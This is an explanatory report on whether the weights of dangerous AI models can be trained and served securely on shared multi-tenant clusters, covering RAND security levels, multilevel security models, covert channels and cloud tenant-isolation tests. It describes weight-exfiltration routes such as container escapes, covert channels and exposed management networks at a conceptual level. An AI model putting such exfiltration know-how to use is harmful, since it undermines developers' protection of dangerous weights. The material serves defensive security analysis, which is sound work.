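# Can dangerous model weights be trained and served safely on shared multi-tenant clusters?

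## Model weights, shared clusters and the attackers in question

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone who holds a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Developers train and run their largest models on clusters, which are groups of servers joined by a fast network and filled with accelerators. Accelerators are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Many developers rent at least part of this hardware, either from the big cloud companies or from neoclouds, newer firms that mainly rent out accelerators. A cluster whose hardware is shared by several customers is called multi-tenant, and each of those customers is a tenant.

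A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. It fits on a portable drive and crosses a network link of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put some frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, at 1 terabyte or larger already.

### What a thief gains

RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data and research. Someone who steals the weights avoids all these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together) and the computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

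Most of the developer's protections don't apply to stolen weights, because account bans, usage monitoring and filters run on the developer's own servers. Refusals trained into the weights are copied with the file, but according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

A developer cannot recall stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, because every copy works as well as the original and the developer has no way to find them all. RAND knows of at least one irreversible leak of a then-leading model, and perhaps a second, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, points out that large models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. This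 gives the authorities a little leverage, but it helps little against a state with its own data centres.

Those two cases were leaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft as of December 2025, so the evidence on shared clusters comes from laboratory attacks, product documents and expert judgement.

### Which models count as dangerous

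Most models do not need this kind of protection, and guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights. Here, a model is "dangerous" when its developer judges that it has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, this duty applies during development, whatever the plans for release, and therefore covers the training cluster too.

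Developers have begun to encounter these thresholds. OpenAI took extra precautions in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework that sets the thresholds. Anthropic's original 2023 policy followed a similar if-then principle, under which certain capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, would trigger stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights.

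A "covered model" is one that its developer has placed in the most protected class. The term comes from the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The weakness of this class is that the developer decides which of its models belong in it, and the developer also has the most to gain from using cheap hardware.

### Training and serving

Training a frontier model uses thousands of connected accelerators for weeks. They work in step and constantly exchange results, so a slow or interrupted machine delays the rest. A training run therefore usually fills whole servers, leaving little reason for another customer's program to run on them. The run may still share other parts of the cluster with other customers, including the network, the storage system that receives its regular saved copies (checkpoints), and the operator's management software.

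Serving means running the finished model to answer requests. The developer keeps many copies of the model in many places, close to users and wherever capacity is available. Demand rises and falls through the day, so some of the hardware sits idle for hours, and filling those hours with other work saves money. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights during serving, says that training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control, while serving spreads over rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant sites. The paper offers this contrast as background and does not measure it, but it fits the economics of serving.

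A developer who serves the terabyte model from a hundred places must guard a hundred complete files, and a thief needs only one of them. The weights in a serving copy also stay the same across millions of requests, as *CloakLM* notes, so an attacker who can extract only a little at a time may collect the whole file over months. During training the weights change at every step, so fragments taken on different days do not belong to the same model. Checkpoints weaken this protection, because each one is a fixed file, and one from late in the run may be nearly as good as the finished model.

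Models are also hard to isolate while they are being served. RAND assumes that frontier models must be available online, typically through an API, and treats this as a hard constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate them. In a later guide to the AI lifecycle, RAND describes deployed models as prime targets because they are connected to infrastructure and external networks.

### Degrees of sharing

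In the closest form of sharing, many users share one copy of a model. The serving software gathers requests from different people and runs them through the same weights together. These users also share the accelerator's memory and often a store of intermediate results. They cannot run their own code, since they only send and receive text. Every public chatbot works like this, so a developer who serves the public cannot avoid it. A user may still try to imitate the model from its answers, but that risk is the same on hardware the developer owns.

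Time-slicing a single GPU goes much further than this, because each tenant now runs its own program. The programs take turns on the chip and use the same computing units, caches (small, fast stores for recently used data), memory and driver software.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one GPU into hardware partitions. Each user gets separate computing units and a separate portion of memory, and their jobs run at the same time. The users still share the chip, its power supply, its connection to the server and the software that sets up the partitions.

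When tenants rent whole GPUs in one server, no two tenants share a GPU, but they do share the server's main processor and memory, internal links, network card and power supply. They also depend on one host, meaning the server and its controlling software, which the cloud operator runs.

For more isolation, a tenant can rent whole servers with no other customer on the same machine, which the industry calls bare metal. These servers still share a network and a storage system with everyone else's, and the operator's management system, which installs software and restarts machines, reaches all of them. Even tenants in separate buildings share the operator's staff, login system, software updates and suppliers.

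The terabyte model is too large for some of these arrangements. One copy fills at least ten accelerators with 100 gigabytes of memory each, so it cannot fit on a single GPU, let alone a slice of one. Two servers with eight such accelerators each could hold it and leave six free, which an operator would like to rent to another tenant. For a model of this size, the smallest practical unit of sharing is therefore a whole GPU within a server. But a developer may judge a much smaller model dangerous, or may compress a large one, and sharing a single GPU then becomes a real option again.

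A tenant may be able to observe anything it shares with another tenant. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, from which an observer learns about another's computation. For instance, if a neighbour's work slows down a shared component, an observer can learn something about that work from the length of the delay. The victim need not make a mistake or know that this is happening. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that two cooperating programs use to pass data against policy. Here the attacker must already have a program on the model's side of the isolation boundary, perhaps hidden in a software library, that deliberately creates the signal its partner reads.

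A side channel gives the observer only what the computation happens to leak, which may be just the model's architecture. Through a covert channel, the inside program can send whatever it can read, including the weights, and the limit is speed. At 1 megabit per second, sending the terabyte of weights takes about 93 days. That is too slow to steal weights that change at every training step, but quite feasible for a serving copy that stays in place that long.

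### The adversaries and RAND's security levels

Three adversaries matter here, and they differ first of all in where they stand.

Another tenant has an account and runs its own programs on its own share of the cluster. It has no physical access to the machines and sees only what the hardware and the host expose. The cloud operator, or a member of its staff, controls the host and can ordinarily read the memory of anything running there, unless hardware protection known as confidential computing prevents it. A state with physical access can also open a server, attach instruments to it, or tamper with parts before delivery. It may not need to break in. RAND warns that organisations will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power for domestic operations.

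An attacker's position does not determine its strength, because a state can rent an ordinary cloud account or recruit a technician. RAND's scale measures strength by sorting attacks into five classes according to the people, time and money behind them, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each class. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) kept the same five classes when they extended the scheme to research ideas, which are harder to protect than weights because nobody can gather them on a few guarded servers.

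| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Rough scale of the attack | RAND's measures that bear on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Standard cloud data centres suffice |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encrypted in storage; standard cloud data centres still suffice |
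| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and more access | No machine shared with other organisations; a cloud network reserved for sensitive data |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage for weights; confidential computing where available |
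| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND's wording is less confident at the higher security levels. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of theirs. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Sella Nevo, who was lead author of that work, has since argued that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states, and makes the case for building one in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The exception for production use is also a limitation, because RAND's strictest benchmark isolates weights in storage but leaves serving a model to the public for further research.

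In the table, the main change in what can be shared comes at SL3. At that level and above, RAND rules out running another organisation's work on the same machine as the weights, including in time slices or on neighbouring GPUs in one server. It does allow many users to query one model, provided they only send text and receive its output. On this view, protection against a well-organised criminal group requires at least bare metal.

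RAND acknowledges, however, that the line is a judgement. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the upper levels. Some thought that SL3 would hold against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Side-channel attacks, which bear most directly on shared hardware, were among the topics they disagreed about most. RAND also did not test the machines in question. Its rule would be prudent if isolation between tenants is unreliable, but it did not establish how unreliable that isolation is.

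No rule sets the security level a model needs once it reaches a given capability threshold. Nevo reviewed the developers' frameworks of the time and found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. By Nevo's reading, a developer could call a model dangerous and still keep it on hardware that RAND considers adequate only against opportunistic attackers.

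### The question, stated precisely

Whether the cloud is safe for dangerous models depends on the activity, the degree of sharing and the attacker, so evidence can settle the question only when all three are specified. For example, can a developer safely serve a covered model on ten GPUs while another tenant, the only attacker, uses the remaining six? The answer may be yes for that tenant but no for the operator's technician, and it may also change if the developer is training the model instead of serving it.

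"Safe" here means above all that the adversary cannot obtain a usable copy of the weights. An attack that discloses only the architecture is a lesser failure, and one that lets another tenant alter the weights without reading them is a different kind of failure. Protecting the weights from other tenants also prevents only some kinds of theft. RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights, including bribery, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers, and most of them work equally well against a developer who does not share a cluster.

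Published evidence is more informative about some adversaries than about others. University researchers can rent the same GPUs as any tenant and report what they manage to extract, so a long public record of failed attempts would be some evidence of safety against attackers with similar resources. States do not publish their attacks, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of a known attack is therefore weak evidence of safety against states.

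## Lattice access models and what they require of training and serving

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted a single computer to serve people with different security clearances at the same time, so it paid the research company MITRE to define "secure" for such a machine. MITRE's rules became the basis of multilevel security, the practice of handling information at several sensitivity levels so that it never reaches people who aren't cleared for it. A developer who keeps a covered model on a shared cluster has a similar problem. The military rules suit training fairly well, but serving is harder because the rules count every answer to a member of the public as a leak.

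### Labels and the two rules

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave every file and running program a label consisting of a level and a set of need-to-know categories, or compartments. The level might be Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and a compartment might be an individual project. Levels run from low to high, but compartments have no order, so a biology project is neither above nor below a cyber project.

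A label (L1, C1) dominates another label (L2, C2) if level L1 is at least as high as L2 and C1 contains every compartment in C2. For example, (Secret, {biology, cyber}) dominates (Confidential, {biology}). Neither (Top Secret, {biology}) nor (Secret, {cyber}) dominates the other, because the first lacks the cyber compartment and the second has a lower level.

The model that Bell and LaPadula built on these labels has two rules:

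- No read up: a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.
- No write down: a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label.

A program that both reads and changes a file must therefore have the same label as the file. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986), a later restatement of the rules, states this explicitly.

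Any filing system for secrets would ban reading up, but the ban on writing down exists because people run programs they did not write. In the third volume of the MITRE series, Bell (1974) explained that a program able to read a highly classified file and write to a less classified one might copy material from the first into the second. The second file's label would then be wrong, and the system would have lost control of the information. The system must therefore forbid the combination, even for a program that has done nothing suspicious. This reasoning applies directly to an AI cluster, where the software that loads the weights includes a great deal of outside code. If the system enforces the rule, a malicious library can read the weights but cannot copy them into a file with a lower label.

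Some programs cannot work without breaking the rule. Bell exempted these "trusted subjects", but only if somebody had shown that they would not mix information of different levels in the way the rule is meant to prevent. A downgrade, the authorised release of information from a higher level to a lower one, needs such a program.

### What label a trained model takes

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out which label a computed result should have. In Denning's model, information flows from a to b whenever a affects the value of b. The label of a result must therefore dominate the labels of everything that went into it. Denning takes the lowest label that does so and calls it the join. With levels and compartments, the join is the higher of the two levels together with all the compartments from both sides:

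join of (L1, C1) and (L2, C2) = (higher of L1 and L2, C1 ∪ C2)

A lattice is a set of labels in which every pair has a join and a highest label that both dominate. Denning's flows are also transitive, meaning that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C. Enforcing the rules therefore takes little work, because a system that has checked each step has also checked every sequence of steps.

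Suppose a developer trains a model on one data set labelled (Confidential, {biology}) and another labelled (Secret, {cyber}). The weights take the higher level and both compartments, so their label is (Secret, {biology, cyber}). An engineer cleared only for Secret cyber work may not read them, and neither may an official with a Top Secret clearance but no compartments. Adding a trillion words of public text to the training data would not lower the label. Every checkpoint takes the same label, as does every log that depends on the data.

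Training causes little trouble under these rules. The training program runs at (Secret, {biology, cyber}), reads data whose labels it dominates, and writes checkpoints at its own label, so information flows only upwards. The exceptions are small outputs, such as a progress chart on an office screen that people without the clearance can see.

Suppose an uncleared user sends the finished model a question. The question moves up, which is allowed. The answer depends on both the question and the weights, so its label is the join of (Unclassified, {}) and (Secret, {biology, cyber}), which is (Secret, {biology, cyber}). Sending it to the user is a write down, which is not allowed. This is true even of a harmless answer, because the label depends on where the answer came from and not on its content. A refusal also depends on the weights, so it takes their label too. Denning pointed out that a program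 which changes a variable only under some condition reveals that condition even when it leaves the variable unchanged, and the same reasoning applies to a model that refuses to answer.

Every reply therefore needs a trusted downgrade, so a popular chatbot needs millions a day. Bell required that somebody first demonstrate that the releasing program will not leak. Nobody knows how to demonstrate this for free text, since an innocent-looking paragraph may restate a secret from the training data in new words.

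The join can also set the label too low. A model trained only on public text would be labelled (Unclassified, {}), however dangerous it turned out to be. The danger that puts a model in the covered class comes from what training has made of the data, and may not be present in any single document. Denning mentioned a related case, in which a database has one list of names and another of salaries, and the pairing of a name with a salary can have its own class. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) calls the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information the aggregation problem, and states that its approach does not address it. For most covered models, then, a developer cannot calculate the label and has to use judgement to set it higher than the join. The rules permit this because information may always flow upwards.

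### Web data and the integrity rules

Bell and LaPadula's rules protect only secrecy. They allow a program to write to files above its own level, so an uncleared tenant could overwrite the Secret weights without breaking either rule. A second MITRE report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), addressed such sabotage. Its strictest policy, known as the Biba model after the report's author, gives everything a separate integrity label and reverses the two rules. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself (no read down) and write only to data no more trustworthy than itself (no write up).

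Integrity needs its own labels because the same file can require different levels of protection against reading and against alteration. The report's example is a database of interstate transport routes, which many ordinary programs need to read, but whose accuracy might be critical in a national emergency. Model weights need strong protection against both reading and alteration.

Training on web data breaks the rule against reading down unless the training program runs at the lowest integrity level, where web data belongs because anyone can publish a web page. The weights it produces must be at that level too, so the developer may not rely on the model for anything more trusted, such as approving changes to the cluster's own security software.

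The report also considered looser policies. The low-water mark policy lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's integrity to that of the least trustworthy item it has read. This only delays the same result for a training run, which can write only low-integrity weights after it reads its first web page. The report called this behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program can lose the right to modify files it needs and must restart to regain it. The ring policy, named after the protection rings of the Multics operating system, lets a program read data of any integrity but makes the program responsible for checking it. A developer who filters web data before training and tests the model afterwards follows something close to the ring policy. But the report expected program verification to show that the checking works, and a filter that catches most poisoned pages does not prove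 this.

Serving fits the integrity rules better than training does. Prompts come from strangers and have low integrity, but the serving program only needs to read the weights. If the system denies the program write access to them, a hostile prompt cannot alter the model. The model's answers still have low integrity, which matters when an AI agent acts on them by editing files or running commands.

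### Confinement and the channels outside the rules

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could let someone else's program work on confidential data and be sure that it would not pass the data to its owner. In serving, the confidential data are the weights, the program is the serving software, and the owner is whoever has planted code in it. Lampson sorted the ways out into three groups:

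- Storage that the confined program can write and an outsider can read. On an AI cluster this includes logs, temporary files and shared caches.
- Legitimate channels, which the program has to use. Lampson's example was the bill for the service. For a served model it would be the answers, and also a bill that counts tokens.
- Covert channels, such as the program's effect on the speed of the whole system.

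Complete isolation would close all of these channels, but Lampson found it impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He instead lets a confined program call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. On rented hardware, this means trusting the cloud operator's host, unless confidential computing removes the need.

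Bell and LaPadula's rules govern only the reading and writing of labelled files, so they do not deal with covert channels such as delays. Denning explicitly excluded such channels and considered only operations that transfer information from one object to another, such as copying and sending messages. Even a system that follows every rule can leak. Rushby described how a malicious program with a high clearance could signal to a less cleared partner through its choice of which files to open or relabel. P.S. Tasker of MITRE had discovered one of these leaks. Rushby also reported a result that is a reason for caution about formal proofs of security. Bell and LaPadula had proved a "Basic Security Theorem" for their model, and John McLean proved a nearly identical theorem for a model that lets programs move information only from higher levels to lower ones.

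Goguen and Meseguer proposed a stricter test, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. To check this, take any sequence of commands w from all users, and delete from it every command given by the protected group G. Each user u outside the group must see exactly the same output in both cases:

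output to u after w = output to u after w without G's commands

The equation has to hold for every possible sequence. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer did this work, credits noninterference with giving military multilevel policies a formal basis. Unlike the rules for files, the test covers every kind of effect included in the description of the system. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function contained everything the system shows a user, and did not try to describe what users learn by other means. If the description leaves out how long an operation takes, a system can pass the test and still leak information through timing.

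For two tenants on a cluster, noninterference requires that one tenant see the same results, and ideally the same delays, whether or not the other is running a training job. This requirement is demanding but coherent. Public serving violates noninterference by design, because what users see depends on the developer's actions. Users would receive no answers if the developer had never loaded the weights.

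Goguen and Meseguer had a better way to describe such exceptions. They considered trusted processes unnecessarily dangerous because these may do anything, and preferred to state exactly what each component may influence. A developer could specify that the weights may affect users only through a release component. Denning's model cannot express this restriction because its flows are transitive, so allowing flows from the weights to the release component and from there to users also allows a direct flow from the weights to users. Goguen and Meseguer's more exact policy is the right one for serving, although it does not specify how much the release component should let through.

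Covert channels can be closed in principle, but only with a large loss of efficiency. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner found that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, while closing covert channels imposed "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". To remove timing signals, each program would have to see a clock that depended only on its own activity. On a shared AI cluster, the nearest equivalent would be to give each tenant a fixed share of the network and other shared components, which nobody else could use even when it was idle. This would give up much of the saving that makes sharing attractive. Lampson's less demanding suggestion was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

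### Which parts of a cluster would enforce the labels

A label has no effect unless something checks it. In the military designs, this was the job of a reference monitor, a component that decides whether a program may access data. According to *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, it must check every access, resist tampering, and provably follow the policy. A small operating system kernel could plausibly do all this on a single 1970s computer, but on an AI cluster the job is split among at least four components.

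| Part of the cluster | What it would have to do | In training | In serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines | Put each job only on hardware that its label permits | One decision may last for weeks | Decisions change through the day as demand moves |
| Accelerator driver | Keep jobs' memory apart and erase it before reuse | Usually one tenant per server | Several tenants may share a server or even a chip |
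| Network | Keep traffic with different labels apart | Heavy, constant traffic between thousands of accelerators | Answers have to leave for the public internet |
| Storage | Check the label on every read and write | Regular checkpoints, each a complete copy of the weights | Many copies of the same weights at many sites |

Erasing memory is an old requirement. Denning mentioned that a fuller version of the model required clearing a memory cell when a program releases it. A driver that does not clear memory passes one tenant's data to the next, even if no one reads a forbidden file.

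Rushby pointed out that Bell and LaPadula had assumed, without saying so, that the hardware enforces the permissions the system has recorded. If a flaw in the accelerator or its driver lets one job read another's memory, a proof about the labels does not show that the weights are secure. The operator's management software and staff must also be trusted, because they can change all four parts.

Enforcement must also be as fine-grained as the policy. The 1977 report gives the example of a policy that protects parts of a file on a system that can only control access to the whole file. The same problem arises when serving software processes requests from many users together. The operating system can assign only one label to the whole program and cannot distinguish which bytes inside it belong to which user. Only the serving software can keep the users apart, and it is a large, frequently changing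 program that nobody has verified.

### What became of multilevel operating systems

MITRE's Air Force project built its first security kernel for a small computer, the PDP-11/45, then designed a larger one for Multics. In 1983 the US Department of Defense turned the research into a standard for products, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces how the government moved from paying for research and special systems to evaluating commercial ones.

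The standard had seven classes, and the upper ones required multilevel security. According to an online summary, *The Orange Book*, systems from class B1 up had to put sensitivity labels on programs and stored data. Class B3 required protection against covert channels, and A1, the highest class, required a formal specification of the design.

Few products reached A1, the top class. Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s on a system intended for A1 that would run several operating systems on one VAX computer, but cancelled it in 1990. Formal specification and proof took years, while ordinary computers improved quickly and cost less. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls that the seven classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. A critique carried by Information Security News in 2001 argued that client-server computing had doomed the Orange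 Book because users now worked across many connected machines. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, eventually replaced the Orange Book. AI clusters are much further from standalone computers than the office networks of 2001 were.

Labels also caused trouble in daily use because they drift upwards. In some of the early systems that Denning reviewed, the label of a program or file could rise but never fall. A program that had read one Secret file and then a hundred public ones would mark everything it wrote afterwards as Secret. Over time, people lose access to more harmless material that they need, and someone has to review it by hand or give more people a clearance. This would be a serious problem on a research cluster. If engineers use a covered model to write training data for a smaller model, the smaller model inherits the label, and so does anything built from it.

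Landwehr (1981) noted that few Defense Department systems operated in multilevel mode. The usual alternative is "system high", in which everyone with access to a machine holds a clearance for everything on it. Ordinary permissions keep users out of files they have no need to know, but if those permissions fail, the files are exposed only to people cleared to see them. Anything that leaves the machine is treated as belonging to the highest level until someone has reviewed it. This approach requires a separate machine for every level, and the classified clouds that governments use today follow the same principle.

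John Rushby proposed a way to achieve some of this separation on a single machine. A separation kernel is a small program that divides a computer into compartments and lets them communicate only through channels fixed in advance. It does not manage files or clearances, so it is easier to verify than a full multilevel operating system. Each compartment can run at a single level, as if it were a separate machine. Goguen and Meseguer observed that Rushby had considered only the static case, in which permissions do not change. A training run that occupies the same machines for weeks comes close to this case, but serving capacity that passes between tenants every few hours does not. A separation kernel on the main processor also has no control over signals inside an accelerator, where researchers have measured several working channels.

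### Do the military rules carry over to model weights?

In some ways an AI developer has an easier task than a defense ministry. A ministry may have millions of documents with hundreds of combinations of levels and compartments, and its staff have to read and combine them to do their jobs. A developer could manage with two labels, one for the weights of covered models and another for everything else. Customers need only the model's answers, so the rule against writing down can apply to the weights file almost without exception. The file never has to leave the developer's protected systems, and no trusted program needs permission to release it.

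The size of the file also makes weights harder to steal. Covert channels worried military designers because many secrets are tiny. A 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes through a channel that carries 1 bit per second. The terabyte of weights would take about 250 years at 1,000 bits per second. A thief may accept a compressed copy, but one a quarter of the size would still take more than 60 years. Limiting leakage was only Lampson's fallback, but it is a serious defence for weights if someone can measure every channel and hold it to a low rate.

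The comparison is weaker for the developer's own staff. Researchers load covered models, change them, compare versions and build new models from their outputs, and each of these steps spreads the label. Strict enforcement would soon raise most of a research cluster to the level of the weights. System high is more realistic for training. The developer reserves a set of machines for covered models and gives access only to people and programs cleared for them. Letting an outside tenant onto the same machines would turn this into a multilevel system and require the driver, the chip and the network to keep two labels apart. Most of the military avoided that arrangement even on much simpler computers.

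How to serve a model safely depends largely on why it is dangerous. If the danger is that someone could steal the whole model and, for instance, remove its refusals, a single answer reveals almost nothing useful to the thief. The developer can then accept answers as downgrades while limiting the total amount of data that leaves. If the model learned from secret documents, as in the example with Secret cyber data, limits on volume offer little protection, because a single sentence can contain the secret. A developer who wants to serve such a model to uncleared users would do better to keep the secret documents out of its training data.

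## Tenant isolation in commercial AI clouds

Commercial clouds give each customer an account, rather than labeling data as Secret or Unclassified, and use several layers of software and hardware to keep the accounts apart. The policy is simpler than Bell and LaPadula's because no tenant may read or change anything that belongs to another. Enforcing it is harder, and in 2026 a research firm that tested AI clouds crossed the boundary between two tenants using only publicly known flaws.

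### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a program with the files it needs. Many containers can run on one server, where they share the kernel, the central part of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. The kernel shows each container only its own files and running programs. Relying on containers to isolate tenants means assuming that a hostile tenant can find no usable flaw in the kernel or in any other privileged program that a container can influence. This is a large assumption, because Linux, the system on most AI servers, has tens of millions of lines of code.

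A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A smaller program, the hypervisor, divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. A tenant who takes control of a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach another tenant. Tenants must trust the hypervisor and the hardware, but not a shared kernel.

Containers on AI servers have an extra weakness because they need additional software to reach the GPU. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides this access, and part of it runs with high privileges on the host. In September 2024, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned of a flaw in the toolkit through which a rogue user could escape a container and take complete control of the host. *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (CERT-EU, 2024) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

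At a hacking competition in 2025, the security company Wiz demonstrated another flaw in the toolkit, with the same score. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that an attacker who reaches the host might steal or alter the proprietary models of every other customer on the same hardware. A third flaw, of the same general type as the 2024 flaw, became public on 1 July 2026, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists its score as 8.5. NVIDIA has fixed all three. Wiz concluded that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and that shared systems need at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. A developer should therefore not rely on containers alone to protect a covered model, even if the only attacker is another tenant.

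### Networks, storage and management controllers

A typical AI cluster has a front-end network, which connects servers to the internet, and a back-end network, which carries traffic between accelerators. On Ethernet, the operator can give each tenant a virtual network so that different tenants' machines cannot address each other. InfiniBand, a type of network common in training clusters, uses partition keys for this purpose and other keys to stop a tenant's server from changing the network's settings.

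These partitions work only if the operator has set every key correctly and no tenant can log in to the switches. If a partition fails, encryption may not protect the traffic. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, which summarises a report by Lava Labs, describes the fast networks inside AI clusters as often unencrypted and poorly monitored.

Storage servers check a tenant's permissions before opening a volume, a section of storage that works like a separate disk. During training, the stored data includes the model's checkpoints. The check protects this data only if tenants cannot reach it by another route.

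Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or update its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) remotely. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, explains that the controller works independently of the operating system and can change how the server starts. An intruder who controls it can therefore operate at a level below both the kernel and the hypervisor. Operators put these controllers on a separate management network and assume that no tenant can reach it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that stolen weights could also be sent out of the building over this network.

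### Isolation hardware

Some clouds move part of the isolation work off the server's main processor. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It can run the firewall and the virtual network, so even a tenant with full control of the server cannot change them. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, uses DPUs to separate customers' work from its own operational functions. CoreWeave's *The Bar CISOs Should Set for AI Infrastructure* presents this separation as a way to limit the damage when an attacker compromises a server, but this is the company's account of its own product.

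Amazon's Nitro and Google's Titanium both run networking and storage functions on dedicated hardware. Amazon also says its staff have no way to log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design at Amazon's request and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine these claims. This is better evidence than Amazon's word alone, but a design review cannot establish that every running server follows the design.

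A DPU protects tenants only if they cannot reach its controls. NVIDIA's BlueField cards give the server's administrator access to those controls by default, and in a bare-metal cloud the administrator is usually the tenant. Wiping the server's disks does not erase the card's software, so a tenant who altered the card could affect whoever rents the machine next. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks access from the server, but the operator has to turn it on.

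### The SemiAnalysis tests

SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that rates AI clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes a search for configuration errors and publicly known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years. The testers had some help from AI models and found no previously unknown vulnerabilities. Another customer with similar skills could have found the same weaknesses.

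Many of the flaws found exposed information about other tenants but not their files. The causes included open management networks, missing network partitions, poorly enforced storage permissions and dashboards with excessive access. At one provider, the monitoring screen separated the tenants, but the credential behind it gave access to the logs and performance data of all of them, including banks, telecommunications companies and a national intelligence agency. The data showed how busy each GPU was, the names of projects, and how many requests some served models received. It did not include the weights, but a thief could use it to identify which machines hold a model worth stealing. The provider checked access only at the display, whereas the military designers had required a check on every access.

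Nanos and colleagues also describe two failures of InfiniBand isolation, at least one apparently from an earlier round of tests in late 2025. On one cluster, the testers could see 532 hostnames and endpoints, including those of other customers. On the other, they could find 80 machines on the network but could not get their own four to communicate, so the same faulty settings had broken both isolation and normal operation. The second provider said it had rushed to hand over the machines before finishing their setup.

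The container tests give some support to Wiz's advice. At several providers, the testers used the 2025 NVIDIA flaw to escape a container and take control of the machine underneath, even though a fix was available. That machine was a virtual machine, which limited how far the intrusion could spread. The testers did not try to break out of it, so these cases don't show how strong this second barrier is. Their summary also mentions breakouts from virtual machines but describes none in detail.

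The most serious finding came from a provider that ran different customers' containers on the same servers. The provider's software was more than two years out of date, the network rules meant to separate tenants did not work, and a management service on every server was reachable from the internet. The testers saw three possible ways into another tenant's environment and got one working in an afternoon. They ran code in one tenant from the other, using a second account the provider had created for them.

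A company that serves open models to the public was using the same infrastructure. The weights of those models are already public, but an intruder could have read users' prompts and altered the answers, which is dangerous when an AI agent acts on them. If the company had been serving a covered model there, that model's weights would also have been at risk, because an intruder who runs code as a tenant can usually read what the tenant's programs read.

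All the providers fixed the reported problems, or confirmed in writing that they had, within the 90 days SemiAnalysis gave each of them. The provider with the faulty monitoring system took a week, while the one with the cross-tenant flaw needed repeated reminders over a few months.

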